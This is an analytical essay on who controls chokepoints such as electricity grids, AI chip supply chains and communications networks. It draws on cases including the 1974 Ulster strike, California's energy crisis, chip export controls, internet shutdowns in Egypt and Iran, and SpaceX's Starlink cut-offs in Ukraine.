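During the strike a nationalist politician told the Northern Ireland Assembly that "by controlling power stations one can control the destiny of an entire community." The next few days seemed to prove him right, but the strikers never won their formal demand for new Assembly elections. Ministers from London took over the Executive's departments, and London governed Northern Ireland for the next 25 years. The strike's leaders called it off on 29 May because support was already collapsing.

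Faulkner could end the Executive by resigning, but only the British government could give the strikers an election. Its power stations in Great Britain were working, and it had much less to lose from a blackout in Belfast. London also paid many of Northern Ireland's bills. Rees expected to send about £430 million in grants and loans that year, on top of Northern Ireland's share of British tax revenue. The strikers had no way to replace that money, so they would have struggled to govern even if London had let them.

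They decided which services were essential, issued permits for petrol, and offered to keep the power stations at 60% of output if the government shut down industry. Aveyard argues that accepting this offer would have given them a substantial role in running the economy. But their strongest threat, a total blackout, would have hit their own families and supporters too.

The Executive was also weak before the first power cut. Melaugh considers the alienation of Protestants the most important reason for the strike's success, and support in key industries such as electricity another reason. A second strike in May 1977 gives some idea of how much the power stations mattered. Its best-known leader was Ian Paisley, a Protestant preacher and politician. He and his allies wanted tougher action against the Irish Republican Army and a return to majority rule, which in practice meant unionist rule.

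This time the workers at Ballylumford voted against joining, by nearly three to two. They told Paisley that if intimidation drove them out, they would all leave together, and even hospitals would have no power. He backed down, and the strike was over in less than two weeks. Other things had also changed since 1974. The British government sent 1,200 extra troops beforehand, the police removed more than 700 roadblocks, and the largest unionist party opposed the strike. So the comparison suggests that the strikers couldn't have won in 1974 without control of electricity, but it doesn't prove that electricity decided the outcome.

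Vanguard, a unionist party, warned on the eve of the 1977 strike that a strike "can only bring something down". A blackout would have been a poor way for Paisley and his allies to get what they wanted, because they were asking London to build something.

### Withholding for money in California

Power station owners can also hold back electricity to make money. Suppose a company owns five stations of 500 megawatts each, which produce electricity at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. With all five running, the price is $60 and the company earns 2,500 × $10, or $25,000 an hour. If it shuts one down and the price rises to $150, the other four earn 2,000 × $100, or $200,000 an hour. A small shortage can raise the price this much because most customers don't see hourly prices and so have no reason to use less.

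California opened its electricity market to competition in 1998, after its large utilities had sold many of their gas-fired power stations to outside companies. The utilities then had to buy electricity at market prices, while the state limited what the two largest could charge customers. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak found that wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power, meaning sellers' ability to push prices above the competitive level, and the rest to higher costs and the extra profit that efficient power stations earn in any tight market.

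Enron, an energy trading company, owned very little generation in California but made money by exploiting the market's rules. Recordings released in 2005 showed its traders arranging for a Las Vegas power station to go offline on a day in January 2001 when California had rolling blackouts. The state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

The federal energy regulator resisted firm price limits for months, then imposed them across the western states in June 2001. By autumn, wholesale prices were close to their pre-crisis level. Cheaper natural gas, lower electricity use in California, and the state's long-term power contracts also helped bring prices down. Enron collapsed that December in an accounting scandal, and three of its western traders later pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the crisis.

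The sellers kept their advantage for about a year, far longer than the strikers in Belfast did. A small shortage at the right hour was enough, so they didn't need to keep anything switched off for long. They also wanted only money, which the utilities could pay until it ran out. But high prices gave everyone else a reason to change the rules.

### Two blackouts that ended within a day

On 23 December 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Staff restored power by hand at the substations, ending the outages after one to six hours. The lost supply was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily electricity use. The damage to the companies' control systems lasted much longer, and staff had to do some work manually for months.

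American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The attack showed that people could interrupt a grid remotely, but by the next morning the attackers had no control over Ukraine's electricity. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine connected its grid to the rest of Europe's.

A much larger blackout, not caused by an attack, hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds and cut off 31.5 gigawatts of demand, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Portugal had power back in 12 hours and Spain in 16.

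The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. The 49-member panel found no single root cause but a combination of problems, including gaps in voltage control and the rapid loss of generators in Spain. Operators also have to keep voltage within limits, but it varies from place to place, so they can't judge whether it is safe from a single national total. The automatic defences activated but couldn't stop a collapse that began with too much voltage. ENTSO-E recommends closer monitoring and coordination, and says the technology needed already exists.

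The Spanish and Portuguese operators had legal authority, trained staff and a strong incentive to keep the power on, but their grids still collapsed in under two minutes. A group that seized a control room would face the same physical limits, probably with less help. The operators' workforce wanted to restore the supply, whereas in Belfast a much smaller loss of supply lasted two weeks because the people who could have ended it chose not to.

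### Cutting off data centres first

Since 2025 some American grid operators have gained more control over the data centres that run AI. A Texas law passed that year, Senate Bill 6, covers new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. Utilities must be able to cut supply to these sites when a shortage forces blackouts. The grid operator can also tell the sites to use less or switch to backup generators when it expects an emergency. In January 2026 the board of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, backed a similar approach. Large new data centres that don't bring their own power supply would face cuts before other customers in a shortage.

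These rules are meant to protect homes, but they also make electricity a lever over AI. Local voters can block a new data centre, but a grid operator can stop one that is already running.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the main danger from a concentrated input is losing it, since a higher price barely changes the cost of the final product. This applies well to electricity for data centres. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $45 billion and lasts five years, it costs about $1 million an hour, plus $60,000 an hour for electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total cost by less than 6%, while cutting off the supply would leave the data centre idle and waste about $1 million an hour.

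During a short power cut, an AI company can pause training, move some work to another region or run its own generators. If it builds a power station on site, it no longer depends on the grid operator, but it does depend on gas pipelines and the few firms that make large turbines. The new rules apply to shortages, so an operator that used them to stop a particular AI model when there was no shortage would probably soon be taken to court.

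### Hours and years

The four tests give very different answers for a short interruption and for lasting control.

| Test | Interrupting a grid for hours | Controlling a grid for years |
|---|---|---|
| How few settings? | One: supply stops or falls | Output, voltage, fuel, repairs and prices, which all keep changing |
| How few people? | A few hundred workers or a small team of attackers | Thousands of engineers and plant workers, with suppliers and a source of money |
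| How soon can users substitute? | At once with a backup generator, otherwise hardly at all | Years, by building power stations, batteries and new connections |
| Who can take it back? | Staff who are willing to restore supply | Regulators, courts and legislators, if the staff cooperate |

The cases differ mostly because of what the staff did, as the last row shows. In Ukraine and Spain, the staff restored the supply within a day. In California, they withheld it on their employers' instructions, so regulators could end the withholding by changing what the employers could earn. In Northern Ireland, the staff themselves chose to withhold it, and the government had nobody to replace them.

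Grid operators come closest to being a small group with lasting control. They can keep it for decades because they have trained staff, steady income and legal authority, but the law that gives them this authority also limits how they can use their control. Under its licence, Britain's operator must keep the supply running and use the cheapest power available. An operator that cut off a city to win a political argument would need its own engineers to carry out the order, and the government could soon replace its managers.

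## How few firms and states control the supply of AI chips?

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs a permit from the Dutch government to ship one to China. A few other companies and countries have similar control over one step in making AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models.

### From quartz to a data centre

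An accelerator starts as quartz. Smelters, most of them in China, turn the quartz into silicon metal. Other firms purify the silicon, grow it into crystals and cut them into thin discs called wafers. Five companies, none of them Chinese, supply about 90% of the wafers.

The American company Nvidia supplies about 86% of accelerators but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds each chip on a wafer in dozens of layers. For the finest layers, TSMC uses ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print such fine lines in one exposure.

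The processor also needs to fetch data quickly, so it sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Other firms build the accelerators into servers and install them in data centres, where many customers rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

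### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu compared these steps in August 2026 using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

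The market for high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce this score (57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.4.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
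|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Some of these numbers are proxies. Akimitsu uses cloud companies' revenue in place of their installed computing power, and relies on trade analysts' estimates for memory and packaging. He also warns that a high market share doesn't always give a company the power to raise prices, because new suppliers may enter easily or the buyers may be powerful themselves.

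The result also depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. Akimitsu argues that his boundaries are right because each step has few or no ready substitutes. That seems right for EUV machines, but less clear for packaging. His packaging figure is for CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process, and Intel offers a different process that does a similar job.

The gallium row also counts countries, while the first three rows and the last count companies. China has several gallium producers, so a count by company would give a lower score. On one of Akimitsu's measures, for example, AI model developers score about 500 by company and more than 5,000 by country. Counting by country makes sense if the government can direct all the producers at once, as China's can through export licences. But the table then compares the power of firms with the power of a state.

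### A cheap input that can stop an expensive product

An input's cost share is the fraction of a product's total cost spent on that input. If the input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by about that fraction of 1%. Suppose a $2,000 component contains $2 of gallium, a cost share of 0.1%. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the component costs $18 more, a rise of less than 1%. But if there is no gallium at all, the manufacturer can't make the component. Akimitsu's warning about lost supply therefore fits minerals even better than it fits electricity for data centres.

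His choice of gallium needs qualification, because a gallium cut-off wouldn't directly stop TSMC from making processors. An accelerator's processor is mostly silicon. Gallium goes mainly into other devices, including power converters, radar and the lasers that carry data between servers, and a data centre needs some of these.

When a material makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, losing it completely is very damaging, but a complete loss is also harder to bring about. A buyer who can afford ten times the usual price can outbid less desperate users, pay for expensive recycling, or buy from a smuggler. World output of gallium is only about 909 tonnes a year, and at $500 a kilogram all of it would cost around $450 million, less than ASML's net profit for a month. After China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, American imports of antimony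 oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and Reuters found evidence that some of this material was Chinese. The German gas cut-off also showed how much difference even a little substitution makes.

### Why the refinery is more concentrated than the mine

The same index shows minerals becoming more concentrated as they move from the ground to the refinery. These are Akimitsu's figures, all by country:

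| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only about 1% of the reserves. Gallium is a by-product that refiners extract from the ore they turn into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is now produced.

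Other countries could reduce the concentration by building refineries, but private investors have good reasons not to. A new refinery needs a supply of ore and committed buyers at the same time. Its Chinese rivals have had decades to cut their costs, and they can lower prices until the newcomer fails. Molycorp's bankruptcy after the rare-earth scare of 2010 shows the risk. Akimitsu recommends guaranteed prices for cases like this. In July 2025, the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which now runs Molycorp's old mine, at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years, well above the market price at the time.

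Even at a known deposit, a mine takes four or five years to build, and a refinery for the ore can take longer. Substitutes also have limits. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke instead of mining it, but China makes more than 90% of the synthetic graphite used in batteries. Ordinary ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are only about a tenth as strong as rare-earth magnets. Manufacturers have had more success reducing the amount of rare earths in each product, which has fallen by almost 30% since 2010.

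### The US licence for AI chips

No company in this chain can freely choose its customers. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that use American technology from supplying Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, without a licence. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about 14% of its revenue. TSMC stopped supplying it within months, although Taiwan's government had not asked it to.

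Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the limits several times. The current limits come from *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued in January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. Officials now consider sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but refuse anything more powerful by default.

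A chip is within the limits if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just within both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, is well over them, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

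The rule also caps Chinese sales of each product at half of what the company has shipped to American customers. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, have an independent laboratory test the chips, and list any remote users from China and seven other places. The department expected about 100 extra licence applications a year, so a few officials can control much of a large country's access to these chips by changing two numbers and ruling on those applications. They also learn from the applications who uses the chips, which is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described.

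But Chinese companies could avoid the limits by renting computing power from foreign data centres that other companies owned. Sales to any buyer whose ultimate parent company was in China already required a licence, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at remote use on 16 November 2026. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers.

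Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that sellers also need new licences to sell AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. The department issued the rule without asking for public comment, and it took effect three days later. According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards.

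Congress may soon take some of that discretion away. Three bills on chip exports are likely to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A president could then no longer offer those chips in a negotiation.

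### Who decides for ASML?

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the export licence. The Dutch government has since also restricted exports of ASML's more advanced DUV machines. The MATCH Act, another of the three bills, would go further by pushing American allies to adopt US rules on chipmaking equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), allies would have 150 days to do so before the United States imposed its own restrictions.

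The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. This could do more harm than a ban on new sales. A factory that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones, but its output would gradually fall without regular repairs, spare parts and software.

ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China, or about €2.3 billion a quarter at its third-quarter rate of €11.7 billion. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the US bill to curb ASML passes, he plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The United States has leverage because ASML makes the light sources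 for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the Netherlands has some because American chipmakers have no other supplier of those machines.

### China's controls, and a truce that keeps getting extended

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the Trump administration, it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths. Within weeks, shortages of rare-earth magnets stopped production at a few car factories, including a Ford plant in Chicago.

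On 29 September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already listed. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered some products made abroad with Chinese materials. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year from 10 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) sets out the American half of the deal. China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to the National Law Review.

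When the year ran out, China extended its pause on the October measures to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The United States extended its own pause to the same date, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Its ban on exports to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The April 2025 licence requirements for seven rare earths also remain, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports.

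The United States and China can both make threats, unlike in Clayton and colleagues' model, where only one side can. The result so far is a series of short truces. China's controls led the United States to suspend a rule it had just introduced, and they have also encouraged new gallium projects in at least six countries.

### Nexperia: the wrong chips to worry about

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost only a few cents. The Chinese firm Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025, the day after the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. It used a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before, and said it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's chief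 executive, who had founded Wingtech.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Most of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban also stopped many of them from reaching European customers. Honda cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. China began to allow exports for civilian use again in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then Nexperia's Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory, and the Chinese business had told its staff to ignore the head office's instructions.

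Nexperia's markets have many suppliers and would score fairly low on concentration, but carmakers couldn't switch quickly because they have to test each new part before using it in a vehicle. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, is therefore a poor guide to the first few weeks of a cut-off, when the time needed to approve a substitute can matter more than the number of suppliers. The dispute also showed that legal control of a head office doesn't bring control of a factory in another country, since the Dutch government could veto Nexperia's decisions but couldn't get its chips out of China.

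### Can China replace ASML?

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already makes fairly advanced chips without EUV. It uses DUV machines to print a single layer in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. The extra steps take longer and create more defects, so each working chip costs more. ASML's score of 10,000 is therefore a little misleading, because a chipmaker that accepts higher costs can make some chips without EUV. But SMIC's best DUV machines also came from ASML, which is why the MATCH Act's service ban matters so much.

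In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production. The Chinese team already knows the method works, which ASML's engineers didn't, and it can study parts from older machines.

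American policymakers disagree about whether the controls slow China down or push it to catch up. Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Clayton and colleagues describe this strategy of cheap exports, and Beijing seems to have recognised it. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, even though the United States allowed its sale.

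### Chips that can be located or switched off

An export ban works slowly because the chips already sold keep running. A company that loses access to new chips can still train models on its old ones, though a rival that starts with the same number and doubles its supply every year will have four times as many after two years. If someone could switch chips off remotely, a ban could take effect much faster by disabling those already sold.

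The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. In one method, a server in Singapore, for example, sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. That rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look more distant, but can make it look closer only if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another computer near the server.

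Some researchers want chips to stop or slow down unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. This would let officials enforce rules long after a sale, but whoever issued the licences could also disable data centres around the world. Nvidia's security chief argued in August 2025 that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable, because anyone who stole the key used to sign licences would gain the issuer's power. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained such features. Even the suspicion that they do gives foreign buyers a reason to buy from other suppliers.

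ASML may already be able to remotely disable chipmaking machines it has sold. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company had told Dutch officials it could do this to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan.

### Four tests for the chip supply

| Lever | Settings | Who can work it | How soon users can substitute | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Sell or not, service or not | Dutch licensing officials, under US pressure | Probably years, with costly DUV workarounds sooner | The Dutch government and parliament, or the US if it can restrict parts |
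| US export licences for AI chips | Two performance limits, a sales cap and a list of places | The president, the Commerce Secretary and a few officials | Years for the best chips, less for weaker Chinese ones | Congress or a later president, with courts playing a small part |
| Chinese mineral licences | Approve, delay or refuse | China's leaders and its commerce ministry | Months for partial workarounds, years for new refineries | China's leaders |
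| Remote disabling (mostly proposed) | A chip runs or not | Whoever holds the signing keys | Hardly at all for chips already installed | Depends on who else has keys |

American export licensing for chips is probably the easiest of these levers for a small faction to capture. It already depends on a few people's judgment, and the law exempts most export decisions from the usual public consultation and court review. A faction that controlled the Commerce Department could choose which foreign buyers get chips and which are cut off, without having to persuade Nvidia or TSMC.

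The companies have much less freedom. If ASML cut off a customer to get its way in politics, the Dutch government could intervene, as it did at Nexperia, and the United States could withhold parts. TSMC depends on ASML's machines, American software and Taiwan's government, so it couldn't hold out alone for long either. Being hard to replace can earn a company billions and some political influence, but the company still needs a government's permission to choose its customers. A Dutch minister flew to Washington in June to lobby against the MATCH Act, and Nvidia's lobbying helped persuade Trump to allow H200 sales to China.

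## Who can cut or steer communications?

SpaceX, which runs the satellite internet service Starlink, has been freer to act than ASML or Nvidia. It reportedly cut off service to part of an army during a battle on one man's order. Most companies that carry messages have less freedom, and blocking messages gives them little control over what people believe.

### What a message passes through

A video sent from a phone in Nairobi to one in Lisbon travels by radio to a phone mast, then through fibre-optic cables on land and under the sea. A satellite can carry it where there is no good cable. The operator of a cable or satellite can switch it off, and an enemy can cut a cable, as Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables in 1914.

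The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each of which announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a provider withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer send data to its customers. A provider can also announce addresses that belong to someone else. Pakistan Telecom did this in February 2008 while trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to its network and was lost.

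The student's phone also has to look up the video site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), a directory shared across the internet. The company that runs the directory for names ending in .com can delete or redirect any of them. American officials used this power in June 2021 to seize the names of dozens of Iranian-linked news sites. One of the sites, Press TV, soon came back under Iran's own ending, .ir.

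A cloud company stores the video and can close the site's account. Amazon Web Services did this to the social network Parler in January 2021, and Parler took about a month to return with another host. The platform decides whether to keep the video and whom to show it to.

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the companies that carry it can block or slow a video but can't edit it. The platform that hosts the video can block or edit it, and can also change how many people see it. Control of cables and networks is therefore useful mainly for cutting communications, and steering what people see mostly requires control of a platform.

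A government can push people towards a platform it controls by slowing down a rival. In February 2026 Russia's internet censor slowed the messaging app Telegram while promoting a Russian app called MAX. Many Russian army units relied on Telegram to send coordinates and organise air defences (Kolomychenko 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*). After protests from the military's supporters, officials agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone.

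### Shutdowns in Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran

| Shutdown | Duration | Population | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | About 5 days | About 80 million | The president resigned nine days after access returned |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | 48 hours | About 44 million | It faced no obvious threat and stayed in power |
| Iran, January 2026 | About 20 days | About 90 million | It crushed mass protests and stayed in power |
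| Iran, February–May 2026 | About 88 days | About 90 million | It stayed in power through a war |

Egypt's government began shutting down internet access just after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days into mass protests. Within about half an hour, the main internet providers had withdrawn nearly all their address announcements, which other networks need to route traffic to them. One provider, which served the stock exchange, kept working until the 31st. Access returned on 2 February, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on the 11th.

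The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that the shutdown helped the protesters. People who couldn't follow events from home went outside to find out what was happening, and protests spread from the centre of Cairo to many neighbourhoods, which made them harder to police. But activists had already called for huge protests on 28 January, so nobody knows how many people would have come without the shutdown.

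Afghanistan's Taliban government, on the orders of its supreme leader, first cut fibre connections in some provinces to prevent "immorality", according to AFP's *Mobile, internet restored across Afghanistan* (2025). Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* records that as many as 15 provinces lost service. At 5pm on 29 September the whole country went offline. Mobile calls and text messages failed too, according to the UN's *Out of reach* (2025). CBS News reported that flights stopped and people couldn't reach their banks.

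Taliban officials denied imposing a ban and blamed decaying cables, according to The National (2025). That explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier cuts, which a provincial spokesman had announced. The outage disrupted the government's own phone and banking services along with everyone else's, and service returned after two days.

Iran's government kept the country offline for much longer. It first cut internet access on 8 January 2026, during protests over the economy and a collapsing currency. Security forces killed thousands of people, or tens of thousands according to Western estimates cited by Ynetnews, before access mostly returned on 27 January. The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. The government cited espionage and cyberattacks, but it kept the country offline for about seven weeks after a ceasefire on 8 April. By 26 May, Iranians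 had been cut off for nearly three-quarters of the year so far.

Iran's method differed from Egypt's. Cloudflare (2026), a company that helps deliver about a fifth of the world's websites, found that Iranian networks kept announcing most of their addresses during both shutdowns, while traffic fell to well under 1% of its earlier level. That suggests the authorities were filtering traffic, which let them make exceptions. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes a two-tier list of approved users and services. SBS reported that a slow domestic network also kept basic services running. Unlike the Taliban, who had cut off their own offices, Iran's leaders could keep the connections they needed while most of the disruption fell on everyone else.

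During Iran's monthslong internet shutdown, young people who worked online lost their incomes, and the closure of online businesses added to the economic damage of the war, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Some Iranians used smuggled Starlink terminals, which the authorities jammed and confiscated.

When internet access in Iran began to return on 26 May, traffic reached only 40% of the year's peak, and more than 90% of web requests came from Tehran. Filterwatch (2026) found that the authorities had reopened the international gateways but still severely limited how much data could pass. Automated monitors could therefore register a recovery that most users hardly noticed. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) concluded in early June that it had not.

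### Did the shutdowns keep governments in power?

Cutting off communications probably can't keep a government in power by itself. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, cut off the internet in July 2024 during student protests and fled the country on 5 August. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, which set off protests that brought it down within a week. The human rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and very few of those governments fell soon afterwards. But most governments survive most crises, and the ones that cut off the internet are often in trouble already, so counting how many survived can't show whether shutdowns help them stay in power.

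The behaviour of the security forces explains more than blackouts do about which leaders stayed in power. In Egypt and Bangladesh the army wouldn't shoot enough protesters to save the leader, while in Iran the security forces did. Iran's blackout probably helped them by making it harder for people to organise, film the killings or learn how many others were protesting, but the government still needed thousands of armed men who would obey.

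### Starlink and the Ukrainian army

Starlink's customers connect to satellites a few hundred kilometres up through a terminal, a dish about the size of a pizza box. SpaceX can decide where the service works, which terminals can use it and how fast a terminal may move while connected. It has used all three controls in Ukraine.

The most serious use of the power to cut communications came around 30 September 2022, when Ukraine was retaking territory in the Kherson region. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, according to three people familiar with the order cited in The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. The engineer told colleagues, "We have to do this," and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connections, artillery units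 struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed.

The sources thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a worry some American officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it. The cut-off delayed one operation, but Ukraine still recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

In the better-known Crimea case, Musk's biographer wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. The biographer later accepted that his account was flawed. Refusing to turn on a service can affect a battle as much as cutting it off, but it is much easier to defend in public.

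In February 2026 SpaceX used the second setting against Russia. Russian troops had been getting terminals through other countries, and in late 2025 they began attaching them to attack drones. Ukraine drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disabled all others in the country. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that soldiers register terminals through a military system, companies through a government website and civilians at local service centres. SpaceX also shut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour.

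Ukrainian forces advanced ten to twelve kilometres in two places within weeks of the Starlink cut-off, according to the Atlantic Council, although their offensive had begun before it. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff* cites analysts who called the gains tactical rather than strategic. Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic lines, and they tried to recruit or bribe Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Kolomychenko expected the cut-off to cause inconvenience and inefficiency but no collapse of command.

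This cut-off worked unusually well because SpaceX could disable any terminal, and Ukrainian officials had the local knowledge, which SpaceX lacked, to tell a Ukrainian medic's terminal from a Russian drone pilot's. Together they could cut off one side in a war and leave the other connected.

### The speed limit of October 2026

Ukraine's drones mostly use Starshield, SpaceX's service for military and government customers. On 14 October Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, reported that Starshield terminals had stopped working above 100 miles an hour. The limit ruled out jet-powered drones but left slower ones connected. Nobody had warned the army, and several missions were disrupted, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

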